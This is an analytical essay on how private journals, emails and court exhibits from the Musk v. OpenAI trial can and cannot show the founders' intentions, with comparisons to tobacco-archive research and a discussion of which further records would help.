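Private writing can mislead because people use it to try out ideas. A lawyer could quote different parts of Brockman's entry for 6 November 2017 to support several different accounts of his intentions. He wrote that he wanted Musk out, but also that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from him. The longer extract that OpenAI published in January 2026 includes a list that ranks a B-corp with suitable control first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something else third. Brockman also recorded Sutskever's feeling that they "morally should not be kicking elon out".

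A written thought deserves more weight if the writer returned to it on another day, told someone else or acted on it. The preference for a B-corp meets all three conditions. The wish to be rid of Musk appears in both September and November, but Brockman and the others never removed him from the board. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" is harder to weigh. Brockman told the jury that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, which comes close to admitting that he wanted to make that much.

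People also posture in emails, though differently than in interviews. Musk's December 2018 prediction that OpenAI had a "0%. Not 1%" chance of mattering beside Google was partly meant to shake Altman. Wealthy founders with lawyers also know that a court may read their messages, and may write some of them to create a favorable record.

### Changes of mind and verdicts on timing

A person who says one thing in September and does another in March may have lied in September or changed his mind in between. To call it a lie, a checker needs evidence of what he intended when he spoke. For example, according to OpenAI, Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 that a coin offering could raise $10 billion and said it had solved the long-term funding problem. He rejected the idea in an email on 31 January. Few people would call that a lie, because he could have changed his mind in two weeks. Brockman resolved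 in November 2017 to try fundraising as a nonprofit, and OpenAI says that work on fundraising continued over the next few months. His later turn to a for-profit company should be judged the same way, unless an earlier document shows that he never meant to try.

The reverse mistake is to excuse every broken assurance as a change of mind. A private note written before the assurance could show deceit, but one written six weeks later can only hint at it, because the speaker may have changed their mind in between.

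The verdict does not establish whether OpenAI and its co-founders breached a charitable trust, because the jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* begins by reporting that jurors found them not liable, which is legally correct but could be taken to mean that no breach occurred. The jurors also never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted with "unclean hands" by trying to hire its staff for a rival business, so the verdict does not settle that claim either. Even OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, acknowledged that the decision left open whether his clients had stayed true to the mission, according to Local News Matters.

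After two weeks of trial, the documents alone had not settled the matter. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" and quoted the judge as saying that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". The documents had narrowed the dispute to what people meant, which is what documents are worst at showing.

### The laboratories nobody sued

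OpenAI's founders look calculating partly because their private messages are public. There is no comparable public record of how leaders at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta bargained over control and money. In his emails, Musk describes Hassabis as a would-be dictator, but that is a rival's opinion, and the record has none of Hassabis's own messages from the period to compare it with.

Tobacco research shows that court archives can lack documents from companies that were not sued. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* could provide little information about the past interests of Imperial Tobacco, JTI and Swedish Match, because the lawsuits that opened the archives did not involve them. The researchers also found no documents showing sustained industry opposition to a 1992 ban on snus, a type of oral tobacco, and had to consider whether the industry had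 stayed quiet or the collections were incomplete. Documents can also be missing from part of a company. For *“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China*, researchers had limited access to documents from British American Tobacco's Chinese subsidiary because it had not been a defendant.

The court record exposes some people more than others, even among OpenAI's founders. Brockman is the only one of them known to have kept a journal. His motives seem more mercenary than Altman's partly because he wrote them down, and Altman may have had similar thoughts that he never recorded.

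Comparisons between labs should therefore use evidence that exists for all of them, such as corporate filings, published safety policies and statements to legislatures. The court record can show that OpenAI's leaders fell short of what they said in interviews, but not that they did so by more than their competitors.

### Which further papers would help

The full transcripts would help soonest, because they already exist. Court rules forbid recording a jury trial, so the official transcript is the only complete public account of what most witnesses told the jury. The transcript relies on text supplied by the parties for testimony played from video, because Gonzalez Rogers excused the court reporter from transcribing long recordings. The complete depositions of Altman, Murati and McCauley would show which qualifications the lawyers cut from the extracts.

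Among the sealed and unpublished exhibits, Sutskever's two memos matter most. If they were published, readers could see Murati's screenshots and their dates instead of relying on Sutskever's summary. Publishing all of Brockman's journal from August 2017 to March 2019 would show whether the disputed lines reflected his usual thinking or bad moods, but it would also expose many private details unrelated to OpenAI.

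Board minutes could settle more of Toner's claims than any other source. They should record what Altman told the directors about safety reviews and the startup fund, and whether anyone mentioned ChatGPT before its release. Minutes have their own bias, because companies usually keep them short and lawyers often review them. The slides and emails directors received before each meeting would be a useful check.

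Documents from people and companies outside the suit would be the hardest to get, but they might be the most valuable because neither side chose them. Google's records could confirm or refute the story of the fight over Sutskever. Records from donors who turned OpenAI down in 2017 and 2018 could show how hard it tried to remain a charity, and Anthropic's notes of the November 2023 call would be direct evidence in the dispute between Sutskever and Toner.

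Someone also has to preserve the documents that are already public. Gonzalez Rogers ordered the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m., which helped reporters during the trial but did not create an archive. The UCSF Industry Documents Library recommends that a settlement or judgment include money for processing documents and keeping them free to read long term. Musk's case ended without a settlement, and because of the jury's verdict on timing, the judge had no occasion to order such a remedy.
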